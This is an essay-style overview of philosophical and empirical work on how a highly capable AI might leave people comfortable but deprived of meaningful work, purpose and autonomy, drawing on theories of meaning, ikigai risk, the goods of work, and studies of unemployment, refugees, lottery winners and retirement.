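# How a superintelligent system could take away human meaning and autonomy

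## What could be lost, and the terms used to describe it

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns bodily or material harm, such as extinction, war or mass poverty. A smaller literature, much of it by philosophers, concerns the possibility that an AI far more capable than people could keep them alive, healthy and rich, but leave them with little purpose or little say over how their lives go. Philosophers discuss the loss of purpose as a loss of meaning in life, and the loss of say as a loss of autonomy. They disagree about how likely either loss is, and some doubt that what people would lose is worth keeping.

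Suppose a woman, Marta, lives in a world that a superintelligent system runs well. She has more money than she can spend. The system found and cured her father's cancer before he had symptoms. She trained as a bridge engineer, but she no longer designs bridges because the system's are cheaper and safer than any she could design. Her town still elects a council, but everyone knows that the system's proposal on every important question is better than the councillors', so the council now decides only minor matters, such as the colour of the trams. Marta is not unhappy. She sees her friends, walks a lot and sleeps well. But nothing needs to be done by her, and she could make most of her decisions by tossing a coin, since the system would correct any bad one.

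Someone could argue that Marta's life lacks nothing, since most people in history would have badly wanted even one of her weeks. Anyone who thinks something is missing has to say what it is, and it cannot be comfort, safety or pleasure. The two main candidates are meaning and autonomy.

*Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* (Nyholm and Rüther, 2023), a survey of the subject, describes a milder case that requires no superintelligence. A smart fridge and an app choose a person's breakfast. The person's self-driving car adds a stop at the gym because its seat has detected a slight weight gain. At work, the person mostly monitors AI systems and approves their suggestions. A phone suggests flowers for the person's partner and offers a choice of messages to send with them. The couple meet only on days when a recommender system predicts that both will be in the right mood. Nyholm and Rüther ask whether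 such a life deserves pride or admiration. They note that until recently AI ethicists paid little attention to this question and worked mainly on bias, privacy and who is responsible when a machine causes harm.

### Superintelligence and present systems

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than people at cognitive tasks in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for activities such as noughts and crosses, where perfect play ends in a draw and no intellect could beat a careful person. A chess program outplays people only at chess, but a superintelligence would also be better at composing music, comforting a friend and judging which school suits a child. Someone whose trade had disappeared could not solve the problem by learning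 another. The definition leaves open whether such a system would be conscious and what it would aim at. Arguments about meaning mostly assume that it would do what people want or what is good for them.

There is no agreed example of a superintelligent system, though AI has recently advanced quickly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on the proof for about six weeks with Claude, the company's model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, two organisations reviewed the proof's computer code and announced on 21 November that they were confident it was correct. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann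 Hypothesis*, written before those reviews, explains that a computer can check each step of such a proof, but people must still confirm that the code states the right problem. The institute that offers a prize for a solution waits at least two years after publication before awarding it. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still called the hypothesis unsolved at about the time of the announcement. It also reported that current systems make basic errors in long projects and produce false information, and that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, thinks superintelligence is very close, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), but that is one executive's forecast. The arguments about Marta concern a system that may not yet exist, so applying evidence from present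 systems to them requires extrapolation.

### Meaning in life

Meaning in life is a value that a person's life can have in varying degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026) distinguishes it from the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether the human race as a whole has a point. A person could have a meaningful life in a pointless universe, or the reverse.

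Meaning is distinct from both happiness and moral rightness. Few philosophers would call a life meaningful because a machine supplied its owner with lifelong pleasant experiences. The reception of Van Gogh's paintings after his death seems to have added meaning to his life, though it cannot have made him any happier. A person can also gain meaning by giving up well-being for others. Someone who makes a scientific discovery or becomes a superb dancer adds meaning to her life without doing anything especially virtuous. So a poll that found everyone in Marta's town contented and well behaved would not show whether their lives were meaningful.

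Philosophers usually give "the good, the true and the beautiful" as uncontroversial examples of what is meaningful. They mean things like love and helping others, enquiry, and creative work. Nyholm and Rüther's list includes raising children wisely, advancing science and showing others a refined skill. Philosophers agree much less on what makes these things meaningful, and how much Marta has lost depends heavily on the answer.

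Subjectivists hold that a life has meaning to the extent that the person achieves or engages with what she most cares about, whatever that is. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an influential subjectivist, put caring and loving at the centre of his account. Subjectivism fits the thought that a meaningful life is an authentic one, and it helps explain why absorbing work gives people a reason to get out of bed. Critics reply with cases such as a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. He cares deeply and succeeds, but his project still seems pointless. Some subjectivists accept that his life is meaningful, while others count only certain kinds of caring. If subjectivism is right, Marta's loss depends on what she cares about. She may have lost nothing if she cares about her friends and her walks, but she has lost a great deal if she cares about building bridges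 that a city depends on, at least until she comes to care about something else.

Objectivists think that some pursuits are worthwhile in themselves and others are not, regardless of who cares about them. They disagree about what the worthwhile ones have in common. If meaning depends on good consequences, Marta stands to lose much of it, because the system will bring about most of the good results whatever she does. If it depends on creativity, virtue or loving what is worth loving, she keeps more of it, though a well-run world might still remove occasions for some of these. On one view mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, part of what made Nelson Mandela's life meaningful was that he met injustice and fought it.

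Susan Wolf combines the two approaches. In her formula, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A project adds meaning only if it is worthwhile and the person cares about it. Marta's life could therefore lose meaning in two ways. There might be nothing valuable left for her to do, or she might lose interest in the valuable activities that remain, such as mathematics or the cello, because she knows a machine does them far better.

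Thaddeus Metz locates meaning in exercising one's rational nature in exceptional ways. He thinks being attracted to what one does adds meaning but isn't required for it. A charity worker who is bored by her substantial good works still has a somewhat significant life, though it would be more significant if she took pride in them. Whether Marta meets Metz's standard depends on whom or what she is compared with. She might still be exceptional among people, but nobody is exceptional compared with the system. Comparing her with other people seems more natural for a theory of human lives, but that choice needs a defence in a world where people are no longer the best reasoners.

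On the most influential God-centred view, a life has meaning to the extent that it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. Many recent defenders more moderately claim that God would add a greater or ultimate meaning to lives that could have some without him. A superintelligence would leave most of this meaning intact, unless the assigned purpose was something like feeding the hungry and machines had already achieved it. Kurt Baier and later critics objected that if a superior being had made people for its own ends and expected them to defer to those ends, it would insult their independence as adults, much as a master insults a servant's. Others add that people could keep nothing private from an all-knowing mind. Both objections fit Marta's situation fairly well, though the analogy is partial because people built the system and it did not create them for a purpose. A standard reply also applies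 to her situation, namely that being one's own boss is a real good but someone might reasonably give it up for larger ones.

Nearly all the objectivist theories assume that a person has to do something for their life to gain meaning, even if they only deliberate. This assumption makes a world without necessary tasks look so threatening. A few philosophers have recently questioned it, arguing that being loved or resting can give a life some meaning. If they are right about love, and somebody loves Marta, then she has a source of meaning that no machine's competence can take away.

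Nyholm and Rüther add to these theories several general arguments about how AI could affect meaning. They describe a "meaningfulness gap", which opens when AI takes over tasks that people find meaningful and people have no equally meaningful tasks to move on to. They model the idea on the "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine takes over a task for which a human used to be responsible. But AI can also free people from drudgery. This increases meaning only if people have something more meaningful to do with the time and AI doesn't take that over too. A superintelligence makes the last condition harder to meet, since by definition it could do almost all of these more meaningful activities. Much of the later debate depends on whether an activity is spoiled merely because AI could do it, or only when AI does it.

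Nyholm and Rüther's other arguments are mostly more hopeful. People might achieve things with AI that they never could alone, or come to regard it as an extension of their own minds. Those who think some AI systems could be persons can expect meaningful relationships with them, and those who deny it can argue the opposite. Alpöge's reaction to the Riemann proof has something of both the gap and the extension. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which he called the result "a loss of a principal guiding light" and then said he believed it was a dawn across science. He had steered the research himself, which may be why he could feel both.

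### Autonomy, agency and freedom

Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and judgements. Accounts of it differ in emphasis, but they tend to include a capacity to reflect, desires that are authentically the person's, and real options to choose among.

Reflection here means the ability, limited in small children, to ask whether one wants to act on an impulse and to change course if not.

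Authenticity is harder to define. Frankfurt's best-known example compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One is glad of his craving, while the other wishes he were rid of it but takes the drug anyway. The unwilling addict acts on a desire he disowns, and in that sense fails to govern himself. But someone could have planted the willing addict's gladness along with his craving, which is why manipulation is such a problem for theories of autonomy.

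To show why options matter, Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and cannot climb out. He has enough food to stay alive, but he can choose only such things as whether to eat now or a little later, or whether to scratch his left ear. His mind is sound and nobody is coercing him, yet Raz denied that he is autonomous, because an autonomous person needs some choices with lasting and pervasive consequences as well as trivial ones. Marta can make choices that shape her life, such as whether to marry, move to the coast or have another child. She therefore probably passes Raz's test in her private life, but probably not as a citizen, since she doesn't choose even the colour of the trams.

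Agency is the capacity to form aims, act on them and affect what happens. It demands less than autonomy. Nyholm and Rüther, following a standard AI textbook, count as an agent anything that pursues goals in a way responsive to its environment, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner. A soldier who carries out orders skilfully exercises a good deal of agency but perhaps very little autonomy. Freedom, in the ordinary sense, is the absence of obstacles and interference. A person can have it without autonomy, as the unwilling addict does when nobody interferes with him. A prisoner who has thought hard about her convictions and refuses to renounce them is unfree, but she still lives by her own values in whatever she can control. In these terms Marta may be freer than anyone now alive, but her agency has shrunk, specifically her capacity to affect what happens beyond her own household.

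A person can also have meaning without autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose an army drafts a young doctor against her will. She spends four years working under orders in a field hospital, saves several hundred people and comes to care about them. By Wolf's standard these years are full of meaning, though she had almost no say in them. After the war she inherits a fortune. With nobody telling her what to do, she considers her options carefully and decides to collect string. Her decision is fully autonomous, but on Wolf's account it brings hardly any meaning. A subjectivist who thinks of meaning as being true to oneself would at least partly reject the example, and say that collecting string gives her more meaning than Wolf's account implies and the hospital work less. On most other theories, though, the example holds, so restoring either meaning or autonomy need not restore the other. A superintelligence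 that assigned everyone worthwhile tasks might restore meaning but reduce autonomy. If it instead left people alone with nothing worthwhile to do, they might regain autonomy and lose meaning.

### Ikigai risk

Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined the term "i-risk" in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*. It refers to undesirable scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, cannot pursue their individual *ikigai*, a Japanese word they translate as "reason or purpose to live". They place i-risk beside two older categories: x-risk, the risk of existential catastrophe such as extinction, and s-risk, the risk of severe and continuous suffering.

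Ziesche and Yampolskiy's follow-up, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, distinguishes *ikigai kan*, the feeling that life is worth living, from *ikigai taishō*, the activities and experiences that produce the feeling. They borrow a classification of the activities into things worth doing, play, work, learning and teaching, and consider work especially vulnerable. They concede that a person who lost a job writing or composing could continue for pleasure, but expect this to be frustrating when a machine produces far better pieces in far less time. They acknowledge that they have no specific numbers, and propose rates of suicide, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as possible indicators.

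The distinction between feeling and activity raises the same dispute as subjectivism. If the feeling is what matters, a superintelligence could cure i-risk by finding each person a pastime that produces it, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy do look for roughly this kind of remedy in virtual worlds. An objectivist would ask whether the pastime had any value. The questionnaire they cite for measuring ikigai mixes the two. Marta could truthfully agree with its statements about being happy and having many interests, but she would have more trouble with "I think that my existence is needed by something or someone."

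The loss would also affect some people more than others. In Daily Philosophy's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, Yampolskiy distinguished people who love their work and would do it unpaid from people who hate their jobs and work only to survive. He expects the end of work to liberate the second group but to take from scientists and professors much of what their lives have been about. People in the first group write most of the literature on the subject, so readers should probably allow for some bias.

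The Japanese scientist Ken Mogi argues that "purpose in life" is a mistranslation of ikigai, which in his view does not depend on productivity or anything measurable. A person could therefore be outperformed by AI without losing her ikigai, and AI could even protect it by taking over the chores that offer none. He still takes seriously the risk that people will lose their ikigai, and thinks this could hurt them more than losing their jobs.

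At least one AI safety textbook now covers i-risk, though only in an optional note. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe people who are safe and materially comfortable "but existentially adrift", and ask whether artificial constraints that kept humans relevant could satisfy anyone. They discuss most threats to autonomy separately, as "systemic" risks that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment, the locking-in of present values, and enfeeblement, the decline of human skill and initiative through reliance on machines. They also count the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced systems as an existential risk on a par with extinction. By that standard, Marta's pleasant town could already belong to a world that has suffered an existential catastrophe, if its people can never take decisions back from the system. Ikigai risk refers only to the loss of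 purpose, so a population could avoid it and still lose control of its future.

A superintelligence could take away meaning, autonomy or both in several ways:

- Employers no longer need human workers.
- Human effort of nearly every kind becomes unnecessary, including effort for one's own benefit, the condition Bostrom explores in *Deep Utopia*.
- Machines make the discoveries and reach the achievements that people would have strived for.
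- Judgement and skill weaken as people rely on better advice.
- Societies lose control over their economies and governments, perhaps to a ruler that means well.
- AI systems shape what people want and believe.
- The roles and standing by which people know who they are disappear.

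## When people no longer need to work

If machines took everyone's job, as they took Marta's, the result would be what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs humans to do paid work. It is shallow because it affects only jobs. Marta can still bring up a child, learn the cello or keep fit, and no machine does these things for her. In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom finds this problem "relatively superficial" compared with the redundancy of nearly all human effort, though people who lived through it might disagree.

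The end of work may also be only partial. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, thinks machines are unlikely to take most jobs in the medium run, because automating physical work done in person costs too much. She still expects many people to have to move from intellectual to physical jobs, often after long unemployment and at lower pay.

### What people get from work besides money

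In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things people get from work besides a wage. Excellence means becoming good at something and producing things that show it, such as a fine piece of craftsmanship. Social contribution means doing something useful for one's society. Community is the experience of doing things together with people who are more or less one's equals. Recognition is the regard of others.

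A job can offer some of the four goods of excellence, contribution, community and recognition without the rest. Gheaus and Herzog's lonely gravedigger makes an important contribution, but he has no company, nobody thinks much of him and he doesn't feel he excels at anything. The young Marx was achieving excellence as he struggled with difficult ideas, but he was isolated, had little recognition and couldn't tell whether his work would ever benefit anyone. Workers who make cheap, trivial ornaments may have a strong community. Automation could therefore take away one of these goods and leave the others mostly intact.

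Pay is not part of any of the definitions. Gheaus and Herzog connect the goods to paid work mainly because of time. Most people have to spend much of their waking lives earning a living, and becoming excellent at anything takes years. Someone with a full-time job and small children will probably find these goods at work or not at all. A higher wage can't make up for their absence, because money doesn't buy them.

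Full automation would remove social contribution most directly. People used to cross Marta's bridges to get to hospital, but nobody will build a bridge she designs now, however she feels about it. She can no longer contribute as an engineer, and the nurse and the bus driver can no longer contribute through their jobs either. Marta could still contribute outside the labour market, because Gheaus and Herzog count unpaid care as a social contribution and shallow redundancy leaves unpaid care in place.

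Excellence would be harder to achieve, but still possible. Marta has more time than ever to study bridges, but she no longer learns from senior colleagues who catch her mistakes or from sites where the soil is worse than the survey suggested. Gheaus and Herzog cite a well-tested model of job design in which people are more satisfied and motivated when they use varied skills, see a task through to the end and get feedback. An employer has some reason to provide these things, but an amateur has to arrange them herself. A further problem, which philosophers discuss as the achievement gap, is whether her designs would still count as achievements when a machine does better.

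Community is in a similar position. The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, whom Gheaus and Herzog quote, considers the workplace the most important place where adults cooperate outside the family. Part of the reason must be that people have to turn up for work. A choir also brings people together in a common effort, but a member who quarrels with the others can stop coming.

Recognition depends on what other people choose to honour, and for most people today, paid work offers by far the most chances to earn it. Someone who loses their job while others keep theirs will probably lose standing. If everyone loses their job, people will have to respect each other for something else, which could be kindness or skill at the piano, but could also be ancestry or good looks.

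Some philosophers doubt that the four goods are this independent. *Good Work* argues, against Gheaus and Herzog, that most people will want work and the other goods it offers only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, losing the chance to contribute could undermine goods that automation doesn't directly affect. Marta might no longer care about designing an elegant bridge if she knows nobody will ever walk across it.

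The philosopher Jeff Noonan (2019) argues in *The problem with "post-work"* that human beings "need to be needed", and that labour has so far been the main way of satisfying this need. He would welcome a basic income that made people less reliant on wages. But if nobody had to do anything for anyone, he expects that people would lose the ability to care about or value anything. Noonan defines labour very broadly, including giving birth and looking after children, so the collapse he predicts would require much more than the end of paid jobs, since babies would still need their parents. He also offers little evidence that the collapse would be so complete. But he seems right that the necessity of work, which makes it a burden, also makes it matter to other people.

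### The case for a life of leisure

A common reply is that people can find the same goods outside work. The philosopher John Danaher points out that people already achieve excellence, help others, make friends and win respect through volunteering and hobbies, and that they don't do more of this because their jobs take up the time. The physicist Max Tegmark lists many other sources of purpose and self-esteem, including sports, families, clubs and religious organisations. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, observes that if jobs were all that mattered, people ought to smoke more and become more obese, since illness creates employment.

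Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, calls this the Other Sources of Meaning Objection. He distinguishes it from a stronger Better Sources of Meaning Objection, on which the alternatives are superior to work because they lack its bad features. Danaher holds the stronger view. He argues that paid employment is "structurally bad", partly because of its hierarchies and the limited autonomy it allows, and that people would be better off overall without it. (He also worries that machines could eventually sever people from much more than jobs, including scientific discovery and moral problem-solving.)

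Gheaus and Herzog make many points that support Danaher's case, though they want to improve work rather than abolish it. Some jobs damage people's health. Some are too dull for anyone to develop a skill in them, and some leave people too tired to develop one in the evening. Years in a very competitive workplace may even weaken a person's ability to form equal relationships outside it. Some work is itself harmful, such as breaking up viable companies for a quick profit. A person who loses a job like these to a machine loses few of the four goods and gets her time back.

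Gheaus and Herzog think an unconditional basic income would weaken the case for distributing the goods through jobs, because people could afford not to work and would have time to look for the goods elsewhere. This supports the optimists, but a basic income is an imperfect model of full automation. Someone who lives on a basic income and misses being useful can usually look for a job, whereas Marta can't.

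The economist Daniel Susskind thinks work now gives people meaning because they spend most of their time on it and have built society around it, not because work itself is special. He compares work to opium because it gives people a pleasant burst of purpose and stops them from looking for purpose anywhere else. In a society without jobs, children would grow up with other priorities and find meaning in whatever filled their days.

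In Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller gives three reasons why unemployment hurts. Unemployed people usually lose a decent income, they lose social recognition, and they have a lot of time that they never learned to use or can't afford to use well. If machines did all the work and everyone shared the proceeds, he argues, people would no longer lose their income. They wouldn't lose recognition either, because nobody looks down on a person for being in the same situation as everyone else. They would still have to learn to use their time, but Hauskeller considers this mostly a matter of developing the right attitude.

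Bostrom's proposal for shallow redundancy addresses the third reason. He thinks people should develop a leisure culture that educates them to live well without employment. Hammerton reports that this culture would encourage hobbies and spirituality and teach people to appreciate art, nature, food, conversation and much else, so that these could serve as "playgrounds for our souls". The idea isn't new, but Hammerton finds Bostrom's version especially persuasive, in part because Bostrom supports it with historical precedents.

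A leisure culture could plausibly provide three of the four goods. People could become excellent gardeners or chess players, enjoy one another's company and admire those who did these things well. It would provide less of the fourth good, social contribution. Marta's friends may love the dinner she cooks, but they would not go hungry without it. How much this matters depends on how far Noonan is right about being needed.

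Marinescu also raises the question of motivation. Wages get people to leave the house and do work that others want done. Nothing comparable gets people to practise the violin, and AI systems that compete for their attention may lead them away from it. She also doubts that social norms would change by themselves. Women's reported life satisfaction fell over several decades although their economic position improved, and one explanation is that new norms required them to succeed at both a career and a family. Norms left over from a working society could likewise make people miserable when they no longer need to work.

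### Thick meaning and the harm of transition

Scripter, who teaches at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, accepts much of the optimists' case. He agrees with Susskind that the connection between work and meaning is contingent. He also accepts that there are many genuine sources of meaning outside work, some of which may be better than a job, and he leaves open that people in a mature post-work society could live perfectly meaningful lives. But he argues that until then, while machines have taken many people's jobs but others are still employed and society still revolves around work, these other sources of meaning will not be much help to many of those who have lost their jobs, for two connected reasons.

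One is that meaning is embedded, by which he means that a person's circumstances affect how much meaning an activity can give her. Suppose two men spend a weekday morning planting beans in their gardens. One has retired after forty years as a surgeon. The other is thirty-eight, and his firm replaced him with software. The second man can see his neighbours leaving for work, and he may think of himself as what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls a "freeloader". Optimists tend to miss this difference because they compare gardening with employment in the abstract.

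Scripter collects several accounts of how deeply work is embedded in life today. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf argue that jobs let people contribute to society through organisations and equipment that an individual could not easily replace. They expect the loss of jobs to affect leisure and private life too. Santiago Mejia thinks work is the ideal around which Western societies organise themselves, so without it people would struggle to understand what a successful life is. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied the rise in deaths of despair in the United States, found that jobs supported the customs and routines of working-class life. They attribute the despair mainly to the loss of marriage, community and self-respect, and less to the loss of money.

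Scripter's other reason is that he thinks such accounts need a theory of what happens to the individual. He says meaning is thick, in that an activity gives a person's life meaning because of a relation they have built up with it over their life. On a thin theory, it does so because of an attitude they have now, such as enjoying it. An attitude might change quickly, but such a relation takes years to build.

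Scripter finds thick theories in the work of several writers. Samuel Mortimer argues that work is made meaningful by the worker's commitment to it, which he regards as an act of will. Scripter amends this, because people can't commit themselves to just anything by deciding to, and commitments usually grow over years of involvement. Michael Cholbi bases meaning on "practical identity", the description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Bernard Williams wrote of "ground projects", the undertakings that give a person a reason to go on living.

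Scripter's main example is a long-haul lorry driver who regards life on the road as part of who he is. Self-driving lorries replace drivers like him more or less suddenly. There may be excellent amateur orchestras nearby, but he has no training in music and isn't interested in it. The life that prepared him to find meaning in one kind of activity also makes it hard for him to find meaning in others. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

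The speed and scale of automation would make the problem worse, and Scripter coins a term for each. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life. A "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade. A driver whose employer goes bankrupt suffers a whack but can look for another firm. If machines take over all driving, the closest alternatives, such as driving a bus or taxi, disappear at the same time. Scripter adds that this could happen even if automation created as many jobs as it destroyed, because a displaced worker in Kentucky gets no comfort from a new job in Silicon Valley that he can't do.

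Even those who recover may have lost something for good. Scripter draws on Cholbi's account of grief as a response to losing someone in whom we have invested our practical identity. A widow who remarries may be happier than she ever was, but her second husband does not replace the first. Similarly, Marta might come to have a richer life and still be right to grieve for the one in which she built bridges. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who says much the same of a whole society. Lederman thinks a future without work could be far better overall, and that people who remember work could still reasonably mourn it. Scripter thinks a basic income may well be necessary, but he therefore doubts that it could repair this part of the damage. He is also sympathetic to slowing AI down.

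Scripter's argument works best on subjectivist or hybrid theories of meaning. He points out that if meaning depends only on the good a person does in the world, the lorry driver could in principle do as much good in a new position and would then have lost no meaning. He takes this to show that consequentialist theories of meaning miss something. A consequentialist could answer that the driver has lost happiness or a familiar way of life, which are different from meaning.

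More importantly, Scripter doesn't say how many people would be in the driver's position or for how long. He allows that people form new identities, that some adapt easily and that some even find meaning in the collapse of an old life. Some people also have their thick relations in leisure rather than work. A woman who works at a call centre to pay the rent, and who has sung in the same choir for thirty years, has hers in the choir. If a machine takes her job and she keeps her income, she loses little and gains forty hours a week. Scripter has shown that a list of hobbies is no answer for people who built their lives around their work, but he hasn't shown that their loss outweighs the gains of people who did not.

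Scripter and Bostrom disagree less than they appear to. Scripter doesn't dispute Bostrom's argument, as he reads it, that the known harms of unemployment may not occur in a world where nobody has worked for a long time. Children would learn a leisure culture more easily than fifty-year-old drivers would. But the transition to that world could last longer than one generation. If nobody knows which jobs will survive, schools may keep preparing children for jobs that disappear just as they start them.

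### People who already live without necessary work

The ideal test would be a society in which nobody has worked for generations, everybody is well off and nobody is ashamed of not working. Researchers cannot observe such a society yet. Several groups resemble it in some respects, but each differs in ways that affect what researchers can learn from it.

The classic case is Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of it in 1933. One woman told them she longed to return to the factory, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." Residents had far more time to read than before, but they borrowed fewer books from the library. This is evidence against the idea that a leisure culture will develop by itself once people have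 free time. Because so many people lost their jobs together, individual shame is less likely to be the whole explanation. But the town was very poor, and poverty alone can make people listless.

Marinescu cites the finding that losing a job significantly raises the risk of death. The same difficulty applies here, because displaced workers lose earnings as well as work, and the finding doesn't show which loss causes the harm.

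In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of pay. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment, and randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups. People in the work group walked round their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. They worked about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, for eight weeks, and earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group received 50 taka for answering it.

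Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. At the start, 78 per cent of the population qualified as depressed. People in the work group ended up ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing, and 55 per cent preferred unpaid work to earning about $2.50 for a short survey.

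Hussam and colleagues could not determine which of Gheaus and Herzog's goods produced the benefit, but they found little sign that company or service to the community was responsible. A calendar showing the working days in advance made no difference, and the people who had been most idle gained no more than the others. The clearest evidence came from how people rated their value to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they worked and lower when they only received cash, while women rated themselves higher in both cases. The good that mattered most may therefore have been a kind of recognition that depended on the belief that a man should provide for his household.

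In one respect the camp is closer to a workless society than any Western town. Only 11 per cent of the sample reported any work in the previous month, so a person without a job was in the same position as almost everyone around him. If Hauskeller is right, shared unemployment should hurt much less, but people in the camp still benefited from work and wanted more of it. In other respects the camp is a very poor model, because the refugees had fled massacres, lived in severe poverty and could not move about freely. They had also grown up in a society where men earned a living, so they are like Scripter's transitional generation, not its grandchildren. Hussam and colleagues warn against extrapolating to other contexts. For a world like Marta's, the experiment shows at most that an income does not automatically supply what a job did, even when hardly anyone has a job.

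The experiment also offers optimists some encouragement. The researchers had designed the job for the experiment, but they told the workers that aid organisations would benefit from the data. If a part-time task like this can do so much good, people might not need a full career to get the benefits of work, though they may need to believe that the task is useful to somebody.

Lottery winners don't face the poverty that complicates these cases. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 responses, a 69 per cent response rate. They compared players who had equal chances but won different amounts, so that luck alone explained the difference in wealth. An extra $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small effect that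 showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These results count against the idea that unearned wealth ruins people. They are much weaker evidence about life without work, because most of the winners could not have afforded to give it up. Only about one respondent in eight had won more than $200,000, which is less than six years of the players' average earnings, and only eight respondents had won more than a million. Even a winner who did stop working would have lived among people who still worked. A survey of satisfaction also doesn't measure meaning, and Betsey Stevenson's international data, which Marinescu discusses, suggest that the two can diverge. People in richer countries report more life satisfaction than people in poorer ones, but they are less likely to say that their lives have meaning or purpose.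 Because countries differ in many ways besides income, this doesn't show that wealth makes life less meaningful.

Retirement seems to be the closest everyday parallel to the end of work. In his essay for Daily Philosophy, Hauskeller writes that the end of work would be as if all of humanity had retired. He says that some people dread retirement but most find a way to deal with it, even though they have organised their lives around work and have to learn to define themselves differently. He gives no figures for this. If he is right, it counts against any version of Scripter's argument that says people formed by work can never live well without it.

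But retired people have several advantages over Marta. They have known for decades roughly when they would stop, and other people think they have earned their rest. Many have grandchildren who need care because their parents are at work. Hauskeller assumes that humanity would retire gradually and learn along the way, whereas Scripter worries that the change would be fast. Studies of people who lost their jobs at fifty and never found another would match Scripter's case better, but those people face stigma and lost income that a general retirement might not involve. Retirement also comes late in life, when poor health can reduce a person's sense of purpose whether or not they work.

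Hauskeller also compares people who no longer need to work with the rich who have never needed a job. He says there is no evidence that the rich find their lives less meaningful than working people do, though he cites no study that looked for any. If they do live well, that supports Susskind's view that people who grow up without work learn to do without it. But they may be a poor guide to a society in which nobody works, because a leisured class has usually had higher status than those who had to work, and the money to employ them. Such a society would have to give people status in some other way.

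## When no kind of human effort is needed

After machines took over Marta's profession, she still had practical reasons to bring up a child, learn the cello and keep fit. Under deep redundancy she would lose those reasons too, though she would still be free to do these things. Hammerton explains that Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental", because machines could do almost anything better than people, including whatever people now do to improve their own lives.

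In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. He says that having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a human life its shape, much as the shell holds an insect's soft parts together. He asks what would happen to people without such necessities.

The technology this would require is very remote. Bostrom gives two reasons for thinking about it anyway. Humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and extreme cases may show what people's values consist of, just as a particle accelerator shows what matter consists of. Hammerton finds both reasons excellent but complains that the book never returns to them. The point about values would hold even if nobody ever built the technology.

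### How a reason to act disappears

Suppose a person does an activity to reach a goal, and a machine becomes able to reach that goal better than she can, without requiring her money or effort. She still has a reason to do the activity only if her goal includes doing it herself, since no machine can do that for her. People may not know whether their goals include this until a machine can reach the rest without them.

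Marta, for example, runs three times a week to keep her heart healthy and because she enjoys it. In one of Bostrom's examples, tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, so she no longer needs to run for her health. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom also imagines a "plastic" utopia, in which people can change their emotions and desires as easily as their surroundings, for example by taking a pill. If Marta wants only the pleasant feeling of a run, the pill is quicker. She still has a reason to run if she wants to be out by the river, actually running, or to see the friend who runs with her.

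Learning would probably become redundant later than most work, because a machine can write a better essay than Marta long before it can put the contents of an essay into her head. According to Bostrom in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), the machine would have to read how billions or trillions of connections in her brain are configured and interpret what they encode. To teach her Portuguese, it would then have to work out how to change those connections without damaging what was already there or altering her personality too much, and physically make all the changes. Bostrom thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that until then people will have to go on reading, thinking and talking. Once a machine could do it, Marta would no longer need to study in order to speak Portuguese. She would still have a reason to study if she wanted to spend the winter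 in a class with other people or work out the grammar for herself, though the latter aim is a kind of achievement and has its own problems.

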